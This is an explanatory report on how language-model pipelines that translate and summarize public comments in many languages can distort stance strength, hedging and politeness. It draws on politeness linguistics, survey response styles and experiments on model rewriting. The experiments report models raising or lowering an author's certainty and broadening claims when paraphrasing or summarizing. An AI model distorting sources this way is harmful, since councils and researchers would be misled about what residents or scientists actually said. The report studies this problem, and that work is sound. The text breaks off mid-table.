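# How stance strength, hedging and politeness are lost when language models summarize opinions in many languages

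## How opinions in many languages become one summary, and what can be lost

City governments, citizens' assemblies and opinion researchers often gather views in several languages and report them in one. For example, residents may comment on a planning proposal in French, Portuguese and Arabic, and the council then reads a two-page summary in English. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help produce these summaries. They translate the comments, group them by subject, condense each group into a few sentences and, in some projects, rate how favourable people are or count how many are in favour.

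When opinions in many languages become one summary, a comment can keep its subject but change in strength, certainty or politeness. A firm objection may turn into a practical worry, or a tentative suggestion into a demand. Languages express force, doubt and courtesy with different words, and a short summary has room for few of them.

### From the statements to the overall result

The pipeline is the sequence of steps from the original statements to the reported result: translation, sorting, summarizing and counting. Spoken statements are transcribed first. The overall result is the pipeline's output for the whole group, either a summary in words or the shares for and against.

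The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, which draws on 50 cases from 22 countries, treats transcription and translation as separate uses of AI but groups sorting and summarizing as "sense-making". Sense-making also includes sentiment analysis, in which software rates how favourable a text is towards its subject. These tools are attractive because they can process large numbers of comments. France's 2019 national consultation, the Grand Débat, drew 1.9 million submissions through an online platform. In Cambridge, England, council staff estimated that a sense-making tool roughly halved the time they spent analysing written comments on a neighbourhood design code.

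A recent example is the first citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg's second-largest city, which ran from March to June 2026. For a citizens' assembly, organisers choose residents by lot and balance the group to resemble the population. The residents then study a question and agree on recommendations. In Esch, about 40 members discussed how the city should rethink its public spaces. They had no single working language. Many spoke French, English or Luxembourgish, and a few followed in Turkish or Arabic through someone sitting next to them.

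According to *Recommendations & Final Report* (Anton and Thielen, 2026), the facilitators used Dembrane, a platform for recording group conversations, to transcribe and analyse the discussions. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, to help process and structure documents and draft text, and DeepL, a translation service, for additional translations. They reviewed all output from these tools and treated the members' own worksheets, cards and presentations as the primary record.

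DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026) describes the tables in more detail. A phone in the middle of each table recorded the conversation, and Dembrane transcribed it in that table's language without identifying the speakers. At the end of a discussion, the members and their facilitator read the analysis and corrected its errors. Facilitators could then have the analysis translated for colleagues and for the closing plenary, where human interpreters also worked. One facilitator who spoke no French followed the French tables through the English output.

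At Esch the software could summarize before translating, so the translation might start from a text that had already lost some of the speakers' hesitations. Members corrected the analysis in their own language, so only the facilitators' review could catch changes introduced by a later translation. DemocracyNext helped design the assembly, and Anton and Thielen wrote for the company that ran it, so their accounts are good evidence of the procedure but less independent on how well the tools served it.

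The organisers then consolidated the members' 91 "guiding ideas", many of which overlapped or repeated one another in different languages, into four clusters. From these, members drafted twelve broad recommendations with eighty sub-actions. Anton and Thielen describe part of the work as finding the common meaning behind different formulations while preserving what participants intended. This can be difficult. Suppose one card said "Cars must leave the square" and another said "perhaps the square could have fewer cars". An organiser might merge them because they share a subject, even though the second only tentatively suggests reducing the number of cars.

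Members voted on each recommendation by signalling agreement, a minor concern or a serious objection, and software did not do the final count. The facilitators recorded minor concerns, but these could not block a recommendation. The assembly agreed to withdraw a recommendation if more than 8 of the 40 members seriously objected. Because members declared how strongly they felt, nobody had to infer it from their phrasing.

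Pope's *Do Multilingual Citizens' Assemblies Work?* (2026) describes a European Union panel of 150 citizens with interpretation in 24 languages. Twelve breakout groups refined a shared text in English. Software translated it at once into four other main languages, and interpreters covered the rest. Pope reports that machine translation gets worse for less widely spoken languages. A Spanish interpreter told him that AI cannot judge the emotional charge of words. This is the right concern, but her claim needs testing, since she competes with such software for work.

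Human interpreters are not a perfect standard of comparison either. In *Fostering Multilingual Deliberation through Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Kalampokis, Karacapilidis and colleagues (2024) cite research reporting that interpreters tend to simplify, standardise and neutralise what people say. This may reduce conflict, but it would also soften an objection somewhat before any software processed it.

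Models did far more of the work in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users of the company's chatbot in 70 languages. Other software built on Claude sorted their hopes and fears into categories, and the researchers had each transcript rated from 1 to 7 for its overall sentiment towards AI. They counted ratings of 5 or more as positive, and 67% of interviewees fell in that range. These ratings were based on the interviewees' words, whereas Esch members chose between agreement and objection themselves.

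### Stance, stance strength and expressed certainty

Stance is whether a person is for a proposal, against it or neither. Stance strength is how strongly the person is for or against it. Expressed certainty is how sure the author of a text sounds that a claim is true. People don't keep these separate in everyday speech. "I'm not sure about this" may express doubt about the facts or be a polite no.

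A comment can sound confident without expressing a strong stance, as two invented comments on a plan to close a shopping street to cars show. "I am certain this would help a little" comes from a lukewarm supporter who has no doubt about the claim. "Perhaps this would be a catastrophe" comes from someone who is unsure what will happen but may still be fiercely opposed, since a modest chance of ruin is reason enough to say no. Ranking the comments by how confident they sound would give more weight to the lukewarm supporter than to the person who fears a catastrophe. The size of the effect people expect is also only a rough guide to stance strength, since a shopkeeper may foresee a small loss and still fight the plan for years.

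A hedge is a word or phrase that makes a statement more tentative or less blunt, such as "perhaps" or "I wonder whether". A booster, such as "definitely", makes a statement more forceful. Much of the difficulty in interpreting hedges is that the same word can express uncertainty or politeness. In "perhaps it will rain", "perhaps" expresses uncertainty. But a speaker who has already decided against a colleague's plan might say "perhaps we could look at other options" to spare the colleague's feelings. In that case, "perhaps" doesn't indicate how settled the decision is.

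Politeness markers are forms that show respect or spare feelings, such as honorifics, thanks and apologies. They do not necessarily signal agreement, since a resident may thank the council warmly and then reject its plan. Some languages build politeness into their grammar. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) gives the examples of the French distinction between *tu* and *vous* and the range of politeness markers in Japanese. English has no everyday equivalent of *tu* and *vous*, so a translator must either drop the distinction or express it some other way.

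Indirectness means conveying a position, often a refusal, without literally stating it. It often occurs together with hedging, but the two are different. For example, a person can decline an invitation by saying "I have to catch a train," which contains no hedge.

### A constructed example: "It may be a little difficult"

The following statement and the texts made from it are invented. Suppose a Japanese-speaking participant opposes closing the shopping street. Asked for her view, she writes *Sukoshi muzukashii kamoshiremasen*, "It may be a little difficult." *Sukoshi* means "a little", and *kamoshiremasen* is a polite way of saying "may". In Japanese, this wording can serve as a refusal or be meant literally, and a reader can tell which only from the context.

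| Step | Constructed text or label | Stance that an English reader would infer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | *Sukoshi muzukashii kamoshiremasen* | Against (the writer's actual stance) |
| Literal translation | "It may be a little difficult." | Unclear |
| Sorting | "Concerns about implementation" | Unclear |
| Summary | "Participants were open to the proposal but raised practical concerns." | Cautiously for |
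| Tally | One supporter | For |

The translation is accurate word for word and keeps both hedges, so a check that compared the hedges in the two texts would find nothing missing. But an English reader who does not know the convention takes the sentence as a remark about feasibility, so the stance is lost before summarization begins. The sorting label then preserves that reading.

The summary adds another error by reporting openness that the translation doesn't express. Its writer, human or model, inferred the openness from the absence of a plain objection. The tally has to count each participant as "for" or "against", and it counts openness with concerns as "for". The English record no longer shows a refusal, so the mistake will be found only if someone who reads Japanese checks the original.

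A freer translator might have written "I'm afraid I can't support this." That version gets the stance right, but it drops "may" and "a little" and sounds surer than the Japanese. A comparison of the wording would therefore count it as a certainty distortion, which is a change in expressed certainty when a person or program rewrites a text while trying to keep its meaning. Simply deleting the hedges would leave "It is difficult", which still sounds like a comment on feasibility, so the translator has to recognise the refusal and state it.

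The freer version can also be wrong. If the writer were a traffic engineer who likes the plan but worries about delivery times, "I can't support this" would misreport a supporter as an opponent. Even when the writer does mean to refuse, the translator has recovered only the stance, not how strong it is. A polite refusal may express mild reluctance or outright hostility, and it is hard to tell which from the sentence.

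Sharoff argues that language models learn from texts and have no direct access to the intentions behind them. They learn about intentions only indirectly, through the words people wrote to carry them out, which is a reason to expect trouble here. The argument is based on how models learn rather than on tests of what they can do. A model that has processed many polite refusals may well recognise one, but it may still translate it literally if it is instructed to produce a faithful translation.

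### Four kinds of error

Something can go wrong with an opinion at any step of the pipeline, and the errors are of four kinds.

- Intensifying makes a view look stronger, or its author surer, than in the original. "Perhaps fewer cars" becomes "residents demand fewer cars".
- Softening makes a view look weaker or its author less sure, as when "I will not accept this" becomes "some reservations".
- Reversing turns a supporter into an opponent, or an opponent into a supporter.
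- Omitting leaves out a position altogether, or a condition attached to it. "Yes, if deliveries can continue" becomes "yes".

If a summary drops a hedge but keeps the position, the change counts as intensifying rather than omitting. One sentence can also combine several kinds of change. "Participants clearly see some practical issues", written about people who rejected a plan outright, softens their stance and adds a booster, "clearly", that they never used. In the Japanese example, the literal translation softened a refusal into a worry, and the tally completed the reversal. Each step looked reasonable to someone who saw only the step before it.

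An error that affects every language equally can still change a decision. Suppose the Esch organisers had let software infer votes from members' comments, and ten members had seriously objected to a recommendation, enough to reject it. If the software had softened two of those objections into minor concerns, the recommendation would have passed with eight. But when software softens everyone's comments to the same degree, comparisons between language groups stay roughly fair, and an organiser who knows about the softening can allow for it with one correction.

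The softening does more harm when it falls mainly on people who write in one language. Their objections then count for less than their neighbours' only because of how they phrase them, and this looks like a difference in what they think. Anthropic compares sentiment by region and finds negative views of AI among 24.2% of interviewees in Sub-Saharan Africa and 35.6% in Western Europe. The company suggests several plausible explanations, including that fewer people in poorer regions worry about jobs and that new technology there tends to look like a way to get ahead. But if the ratings missed polite criticism in some languages and caught it in others, that alone could widen a gap of eleven points or hide part of a larger one, and readers couldn't tell from the regional percentages.

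## Linguistics and survey research: what polite and indirect answers mean

A regional gap like the one in Anthropic's interviews could also arise before any software processes the answers. People choose their words to suit their listener as well as to express a view, and how they do this varies by language, setting and individual. Linguists have studied these habits in polite speech, and survey researchers in how people use answer scales.

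### Face and politeness

The best-known theory of politeness comes from Brown and Levinson (1978), in *Universals in language usage*. They found that speakers of three unrelated languages construct polite sentences in very similar ways. Their explanation starts from "face", a person's public self-image. Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, summarizes its two sides as negative face, the wish to act freely and not be imposed on, and positive face, the wish for approval and appreciation.

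Much of what people say threatens one of these wishes. A request limits the listener's freedom, and a disagreement withholds approval. Speakers can be blunt or soften the threat. Positive politeness softens it with friendliness, and negative politeness does so by showing deference or leaving the listener a choice. In off-record speech, the speaker only hints, and the listener has to infer the rest.

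The eLanguages teaching page *social interaction and face* illustrates these choices with the example of someone at a bus stop who has no money for the fare. The right-hand column of this table uses invented comments to apply the same choices to the plan to close a shopping street.

| Strategy | At the bus stop | Opposing the street closure (constructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Bald statement | "Give me some money!" | "This plan is wrong." |
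| Positive politeness | "Be a pal, and lend me something till tomorrow." | "We all want a lively street, and this won't give us one." |
| Negative politeness | "I'm sorry to trouble you, but could I possibly borrow some money until tomorrow?" | "I'm sorry to raise this so late, but could the council possibly think again?" |
| Off record | "Oh no, I'm out of cash" | "My mother can only walk a few steps." |
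| Silence | Walk home | Leave the form blank |

All five residents in the right-hand column may oppose the plan equally. The off-record comment doesn't state a position, and a reader will recognize the objection only by working out that the mother reaches the shops by car. The silent resident leaves no comment to summarize.

Brown and Levinson also proposed a rough sum for how heavy a threat is:

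*W = P + D + R*

*P* is the listener's power over the speaker, *D* is the social distance between them, and *R* is how serious an imposition their culture considers the act. The larger *W* is, the more cautiously people speak. Stance strength is not one of the three terms and can affect *W* only indirectly, because rejecting an entire plan threatens its author more than suggesting a small change does. If the theory is right, people may therefore word a fundamental objection more cautiously than a minor one, and a reader who takes cautious wording as a sign of weak feeling would mistake the stronger objection for the weaker one. This is an implication of the theory, not an experimental result. Pizziconi agrees with critics that the theory puts too much weight on calculations of this kind and too little on fixed social norms.

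### Honorifics and social roles

Two Japanese linguists, Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide, took the point about norms much further. One of Matsumoto's examples, which Pizziconi discusses, is the sentence "Today is Saturday". It threatens nobody's face, but a Japanese speaker still has to choose an ending for it, such as the casual *da*, the polite *desu* or the very formal *degozaimasu*, depending on their relationship to the listener. Matsumoto concluded that these forms serve more to acknowledge rank and relationships than to soften threats.

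Ide's term for this is *wakimae*, or discernment, which means speaking as the situation and the people's roles require. She contrasts it with volition, where a speaker picks a strategy such as joking or asking a question. In *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness*, Ide separates the content of an utterance from the forms that show the speaker's attitude towards the context. On this account, honorifics in a letter to the planning office show that a resident is writing to officials, and the same honorifics would appear in a letter of support or a letter of protest.

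Pizziconi accepts that honorifics occur where there is no threat to soften, but she rejects the conclusion that Japanese works on separate principles. Japanese speakers also hedge, apologise and hint in the ways that Brown and Levinson described. She doubts that anyone can cleanly separate following a norm from expressing oneself, and notes that Ide herself had earlier described speakers using or omitting honorifics to signal distance or closeness.

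The dispute matters less for opinion summaries than for linguistics, because on either view honorifics indicate something about the writer's relationship with the reader and little about the writer's opinion of the proposal. A translator who drops *desu* usually loses no information about stance. A sudden switch to very formal language may be worth checking, because it can signal annoyance with the reader. The more likely mistake is to count polite forms as approval, which would make the most formal writers look like the strongest supporters.

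### What a hedge can do

Hedges are harder to interpret than honorifics because they sometimes carry information about the writer's view. In their review of earlier work in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025) say that hedges can mark doubt, show politeness, protect a doctor's or lawyer's professional standing, or indicate that the speaker is open to correction.

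One way to tell these functions apart is to delete the hedge and see what changes. Deleting "probably" from the invented comment "Closing the street would probably push traffic onto Mill Lane" makes the writer sound surer than she is, so the hedge was marking doubt.

Pizziconi takes a pair of examples from the linguist Akio Kamio, "John's plan is not good" and "I don't think John's plan is good". The second speaker may be just as convinced as the first, but he sounds more modest because he talks as though the judgement were not quite his to make. Removing "I don't think" makes him blunter but gives no new information about how firmly he rejects the plan. Other hedges are little more than convention. For example, "I would just like to say that the plan is a disgrace" is no milder than "The plan is a disgrace".

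Software that counts hedges can't make these distinctions from a word list. Quensel and colleagues used such a list and simple grammar rules to find hedges in English arguments. In one argument, the writer opposes mandatory flu vaccination, saying she has a right to decide about risks to her own health. The program marked "I believe", "believe" and two uses of "should" as hedges, which together made up about 12% of the text. But the writer's stance is firm. She uses "I believe" to introduce her opinion and "should" to state what she demands.

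The researchers then looked at how hedging relates to how strong readers find an argument. They used about 5,300 short debate arguments that paid annotators had judged for quality, and 11,567 comments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Debate arguments with more hedges tended to have slightly lower quality scores. On Reddit, each additional hedge was associated with about 3% higher odds of persuading the person who had started the discussion.

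Both effects are small, and the Reddit figure is based on the raw number of hedges, so longer comments may explain part of it. The study also measured readers' reactions, not writers' convictions. Still, the effects ran in opposite directions, which is a good reason not to give every hedged comment less weight. Hedges may have suggested a lack of conviction in the debates but a willingness to listen on Reddit.

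### How people refuse

Refusals are a useful test of indirectness because researchers can set up situations where they know the speaker's stance. In *The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English*, Takahashi and Beebe gave 80 people a questionnaire with twelve written situations, such as an invitation to the boss's party or an employee's request for a raise. Each situation had a blank that only a refusal would fit. Twenty people were Japanese speakers writing in Japanese, twenty were Americans writing in English, and forty were Japanese speakers writing in English, half of them in Japan and half in the United States.

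The researchers split every answer into parts, such as an apology followed by an excuse, and counted each kind. They classed parts such as "I refuse", "no" and "I can't" as direct. The table shows the average number of parts of each kind that a person used across all twelve refusals.

| Part of the refusal | Japanese speakers, in Japanese | Americans, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 4.1 |
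| Excuse or reason | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Regret or apology | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Avoidance, such as hedging or changing the subject | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Positive opinion, such as "I'd love to" | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Acceptance that functions as a refusal | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The Americans were about twice as direct as the Japanese speakers, but the average American still used only 4.1 direct parts across twelve refusals. At least seven or eight of those refusals therefore did not include "no" or "I can't", compared with about ten for the average Japanese speaker. Both groups relied mainly on excuses. The Americans were also more likely to say something positive, often at the start, such as "That sounds wonderful" before turning down the boss. Software that gave too much weight to the first few words would misread many American refusals.

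Acceptance that functions as a refusal, such as a vague or unenthusiastic yes, was rare in both groups, which suggests that people usually put some sign of a refusal in their words. But the reader also needs the context. "I have theater tickets that night" is a refusal only if it answers an invitation for that night, and Takahashi and Beebe knew the invitations because they had written them. A summarizer that receives comments without the question or proposal is much less able to recognize such refusals.

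How people refuse also depends on whom they are refusing. Takahashi and Beebe report that in their earlier study with Robin Uliss-Weltz, Japanese speakers apologised more than Americans to people of higher status and less to people of lower status. Their excuses were also often less specific. If this carries over to consultations, the same resident might send the mayor an apologetic, vague objection and a junior employee a blunt one, without any change in stance.

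When residents comment in a second language, bluntness may reflect limited vocabulary more than strong opposition. Among the learners living in the United States, the less proficient group used 6.0 direct parts, more than the Americans did, while the more proficient group used 3.7. Takahashi and Beebe attribute the difference to vocabulary, since "I can't" is one of the first ways to refuse that a learner masters. The advanced learners knew enough English to reproduce Japanese courtesy, and some wrote that they felt "honored" to receive a simple invitation.

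Takahashi and Beebe also retell a well-known story about Eisaku Sato, then Japan's prime minister. President Nixon asked him to limit textile exports, and he replied *Zensho shimasu*, which an interpreter translated literally as "I'll take care of it." They explain that the phrase is a polite refusal when a politician says it, and Nixon was angry when nothing happened. They cite no source and date the story to 1974, two years after Sato left office, so it is not evidence, but it illustrates how a convention can belong to one profession within a country. Someone fluent in everyday Japanese might still take the phrase as a promise.

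These findings come from small groups who wrote down what they thought they would say. In *Refusals*, Henstock used a similar questionnaire with seventeen situations and also asked participants to reflect on their answers. She found similarities as well as differences between Japanese and American speakers.

### Delayed disagreement and "yes" without assent

Written questionnaires also miss the timing of speech. In work published in 1984, the conversation analyst Anita Pomerantz used recordings of English conversation to show that speakers usually agree promptly and plainly but delay disagreement by pausing, saying "well", or beginning with partial agreement, as in "Yes, but". The pattern reverses when people criticise themselves. If someone says "I'm a terrible cook", friends disagree quickly and delay any agreement.

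English speakers also signal disagreement indirectly, and much of the signal is easy to lose. Suppose a resident hesitates before saying, "Yeah, well, it's a nice idea, but I don't know." A cleaned-up transcript may drop the pause and the "well". A short summary may then keep only "a nice idea", because no other part sounds like an opinion.

Listeners' responses can cause a similar mistake. Dictionaries translate the Japanese *hai* as "yes", but a listener may say it only to show she is listening. English speakers do the same with "yeah", "right" and "mm-hm". Linguists call these responses backchannels. Tone and timing often make the meaning clear in a recording, but a transcript shows only the word. The mistake is more likely when the transcript doesn't identify the speakers, as at the Esch tables, because a reader can't check whether the person who said "yeah" went on to object.

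### How people use answer scales

People also differ in how they use scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so organisers may not avoid these ambiguities by asking people to tick a box. Harzing (2017), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, describes the main response styles, tendencies to answer in a certain way whatever the question is about. Some people tend to agree, which is called acquiescence, while others tend to disagree, choose the ends of the scale, or stay in the middle.

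Courtesy bias is a related tendency, in which people give the answer they think will please the person asking. If some users in Anthropic's study were polite to Claude as they would be to a human interviewer, they would have sounded more positive than they felt, and even a perfectly accurate rating of their words would have been too high.

Harzing's 2006 study of 26 countries found large differences in response styles. People in Northern and Western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than people in Southern Europe and most of Latin America. Of all 26 countries, Japanese respondents agreed the least, disagreed the most and gave the most middle answers. This doesn't fit well with the idea that Japanese people avoid saying no. Part of the reason may be that a questionnaire involves no boss or host whose feelings need protecting, though the study didn't test this. Respondents in China and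 Hong Kong also gave many middle answers but disagreed little, so there was no single East Asian style.

Johnson, Kulesa, Cho and Shavitt (2005) measured extreme responding in 19 countries and acquiescence in 10 of them. To measure acquiescence, they counted how often people agreed with both of two statements with opposite meanings. Someone who agrees both that a street should close to cars and that it should stay open to them is probably responding to the form of the question.

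Both studies found more acquiescence in collectivist countries, where people place more weight on belonging to a group, but their other results conflict. Harzing found more acquiescence where people accept large differences in power and dislike uncertainty, while Johnson and her co-authors found more where these traits are weak. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, suggest that the small number of countries may explain why the 2005 results also differ from those of another large comparison.

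Question format also affects acquiescence. Smith and colleagues studied 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. With agree-or-disagree scales, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that value harmony and similarity to others. When participants instead rated how similar they were to a person described to them, it was strongest in cultures that value self-reliance. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, also found that national differences in response style change with the format. An organiser therefore can't use a country's acquiescence score from one survey to adjust answers to a different kind of question, let alone a set of written comments.

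Response styles can change the conclusions of a comparison between countries. According to *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries*, they may partly explain some puzzling national rankings of how conscientious people consider themselves. In a later study, Harzing found that asking people to rank options removed the differences in response style, since nobody can put every option first. But a ranking doesn't show how strongly people feel, because a resident who hates all three designs for a square still has to put one at the top.

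### When a faithful summary misleads

What people write or tick is an imperfect measure of what they think, and a pipeline can reproduce their answers exactly and still give a misleading overall result. Suppose 100 people comment on a plan in each of two languages, and each group has 50 people for it and 50 against. Everyone in the first group states a position, but ten opponents in the second only hint at theirs. A careful pipeline records those ten as unclear. If the report then leaves out the unclear comments, the second group appears to be 56% in favour (50 of 90), although it is as evenly split as the first.

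Software that applied one rule to each culture, for example by treating every Japanese "it may be a little difficult" as a refusal, would misread some people, because the research describes averages and people who share a language vary a great deal. The Japanese speakers in Takahashi and Beebe's study sometimes refused directly. In Malaysia, Harzing found that Malaysian-born Chinese respondents answered differently from Malay respondents, so a single correction for the country would have misjudged one group or the other. Smith and colleagues found that response style also depends on how individuals see themselves in relation to others.

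Such a rule would be most unfair to people who mean exactly what they write, such as the traffic engineer in the constructed example. She would be counted as an opponent because of her language, while an English-speaking neighbour with the same worry would have his answer counted as written.

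## Experiments on rewriting and summarizing: do models keep the author's certainty?

A language model can change the view a comment expresses when it rewrites or summarizes it, even if the comment stated the writer's view exactly. Two large experiments have measured such changes, both on English scientific and medical prose. Scientists choose words such as "may" and "suggests" to match their evidence, so removing one usually makes the text less accurate. In a letter to the council, the writer might use the same word only to be polite.

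### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite single sentences and checked each rewrite for certainty distortion. In principle, the measure is a subtraction:

*δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)*

Here *c* is the expressed certainty of a text, from 0 to 1, and *δ* is the change in *c* from the original to the rewrite, so a positive *δ* means the rewrite sounds surer. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which *δ* is not zero, and it can be split into increases and decreases. It counts all changes equally, regardless of size. If a model rewrites 100 comments and makes 30 surer and 20 less sure, its rate is 50%, and it raises certainty 1.5 times as often as it lowers it.

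Estimating *c* is difficult. Earlier researchers trained software to score each text separately, but the scores bunch together near the top. One program gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts side by side and choose the one that presents its main finding more confidently. The five possible answers ranged from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.

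The researchers didn't tell the judging model which text was the original. They showed it each pair twice, in opposite orders, because models sometimes favour a text based on its position. They kept the weaker answer if both answers favoured the same text but with different strength, and counted the pair as a tie if the answers contradicted each other. In the task of rewriting findings as news, 10% to 18% of the pairs produced conflicting answers, depending on which model wrote the rewrites.

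In an early trial, the researchers tested this method on sentences that other models had edited to sound surer, less sure or equally sure, with 100 pairs of each kind. The judging model detected 91 of the increases and 99 of the decreases. But it marked a change in 13 of the pairs that were supposed to be equal, so some of the distortions it finds in real rewrites are probably false alarms.

The researchers then compared the judging model's answers with those of 129 American adults, who each judged 20 pairs from a set of 240. These annotators often disagreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The judging model's answers correlated at 0.47 with the annotators' average answer, while a typical annotator's answers correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judging model is therefore a reasonable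 guide to how an average American reader would interpret a large set of sentences. It is much less reliable on any single pair, where people may not agree that anything changed.

### How often models change it

Belem and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They also asked the models to rewrite the scientific sentences for *The New York Times* and to simplify the medical ones for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed.

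| Model | Scientific paraphrase | News rewriting | Medical paraphrase | Simplifying for patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

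Models changed the author's certainty most often in news rewriting, where some adopted the style of science journalism. One original sentence said that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors could make amputation wounds regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept that phrase, while Claude Haiku 4.5 began its version with "Scientists have discovered". Such changes may be reasonable when a model is told to write like a journalist. But the models also altered the certainty of 37.5% to 64.0% of the scientific sentences in plain paraphrasing, which doesn't call for a change of style.

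Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific sentences, but on the medical ones Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

Models might tend to raise certainty simply because the original sentences were cautious and had more room to become surer. To check this, the researchers ranked the scientific sentences by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, but lowered it for only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. If models treat public comments the same way, they will change tentative writers' comments more than confident writers'. Comments from a group of residents that hedges more would then change more than other groups' comments, even though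 the software treats every hedge alike.

These rates include many small changes. When the researchers counted only pairs that the judging model rated as clearly different, the rate for news rewriting fell from 44.3–75.3% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. A council may hardly notice a slight shift in one comment, but thousands of slight shifts in the same direction could make a whole community sound surer than it is.

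People change certainty too. Belem and colleagues applied the same method to news texts by journalists about the same scientific findings, and found a change in 23.9% of them. This was well below the rate for any of the five models, but the comparison is rough because the journalists hadn't received the models' instructions and may have known more about the research than they could learn from one sentence.

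Tests with larger models show that the direction of the change also depends on the model. This table gives the results for news rewriting. The last column is the total rate minus the upward rate.

| Model | Certainty raised (%) | Certainty lowered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 |
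| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 |

The larger Claude models raised certainty less often than the smallest one, but the largest GPT model lowered it twice as often as it raised it. GPT-5.4 mini was also the judging model, which might have biased the results for its own family. When the researchers repeated the check with an older classifier, GPT-5.4 mini still lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

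Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used at Esch, mostly raised certainty when it rewrote news, but when it paraphrased medical sentences, it raised certainty in 11.4% of them and lowered it in 15.6%. So the facilitators reviewing its drafts couldn't have relied on a rule such as "the model always exaggerates".

It is still unclear why models change the author's certainty. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they "believe" and weaken the ones they "doubt". They asked models whether they supported each scientific claim, and found almost no relationship between the answers and the changes in certainty. Belem and colleagues, among others, suspect that training is partly responsible because human raters tend to reward decisive answers, but none of these experiments tested that explanation for rewriting.

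### Whole documents, text length and repeated rewriting

Opinion summaries usually condense more than one sentence, so Belem and colleagues also had the models paraphrase or summarize 500 whole abstracts, and paraphrase or simplify the findings in 800 X-ray reports. The judging model matched claims in each rewrite to claims in the original and compared only the matched claims.

Between 15.0% and 24.8% of the matched claims in the abstracts changed in certainty, compared with 2% to 5% of the sentences in the medical reports. In the abstracts, the models raised certainty 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it, a much stronger upward tendency than they showed with single sentences. Summarizing abstracts is closer to what an opinion pipeline does, but the researchers did not check this version of the method against human judgments. This version also does not assess claims that a summary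 leaves out, so a dropped objection would not count as an error.

Shortening a text can remove hedges, since a sentence is still complete without "it is possible that", and shorter rewrites did raise certainty more often. But several models also raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of news rewrites whose length was within one word of the original. Much of the change came from replacing words, such as "may be" with "is". Giving a summarizer more space would therefore solve only part of the problem.

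A text may also pass through a model several times, as when someone uses one to tidy a transcript, then to shorten it, and then to fit it into a report. To see whether the changes accumulate, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase each sentence five times in succession, working from its own previous output after the first round, and compared every version with the original.

Most of the change in the scientific sentences came with the first paraphrase, while the change in the medical sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of these after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Models lowered certainty at about the same rate throughout. In one sentence, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) was paraphrased to say that they "may be present", and then that they "are present".

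The medical texts contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific ones. This may explain the difference, since each pass could weaken another hedge, but the researchers didn't test it directly. All the chains were in English, and repeated translation may give different results.

In both sets of texts, standard software for comparing meaning still rated the rewrites as very similar to their originals. An organiser who checked a summary with such software could get a high score even if the summary restated a suspicion as fact.

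### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can keep every hedge and still exaggerate by making a claim broader. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the source scientific abstracts and articles, looking for three kinds of broader claim. The last column of the table gives an example of each kind, based on invented comments on the street closure.

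| Change | In the scientific summaries | In a consultation (constructed) |
|---|---|---|
| A particular group becomes a whole category | A drug that controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in certain young patients becomes "an effective and safe treatment option" | "Nine shopkeepers on Mill Lane oppose the closure" becomes "Shopkeepers oppose the closure" |
| A past result becomes a present fact | Coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats becomes coffee "does not significantly increase" them | "Residents found the trial stressful" becomes "Residents find closures stressful" |
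| A description becomes a recommendation | Results in favour of a Mediterranean diet become advice that it "should be considered" | "The crossing feels unsafe" becomes "The council should move the crossing" |

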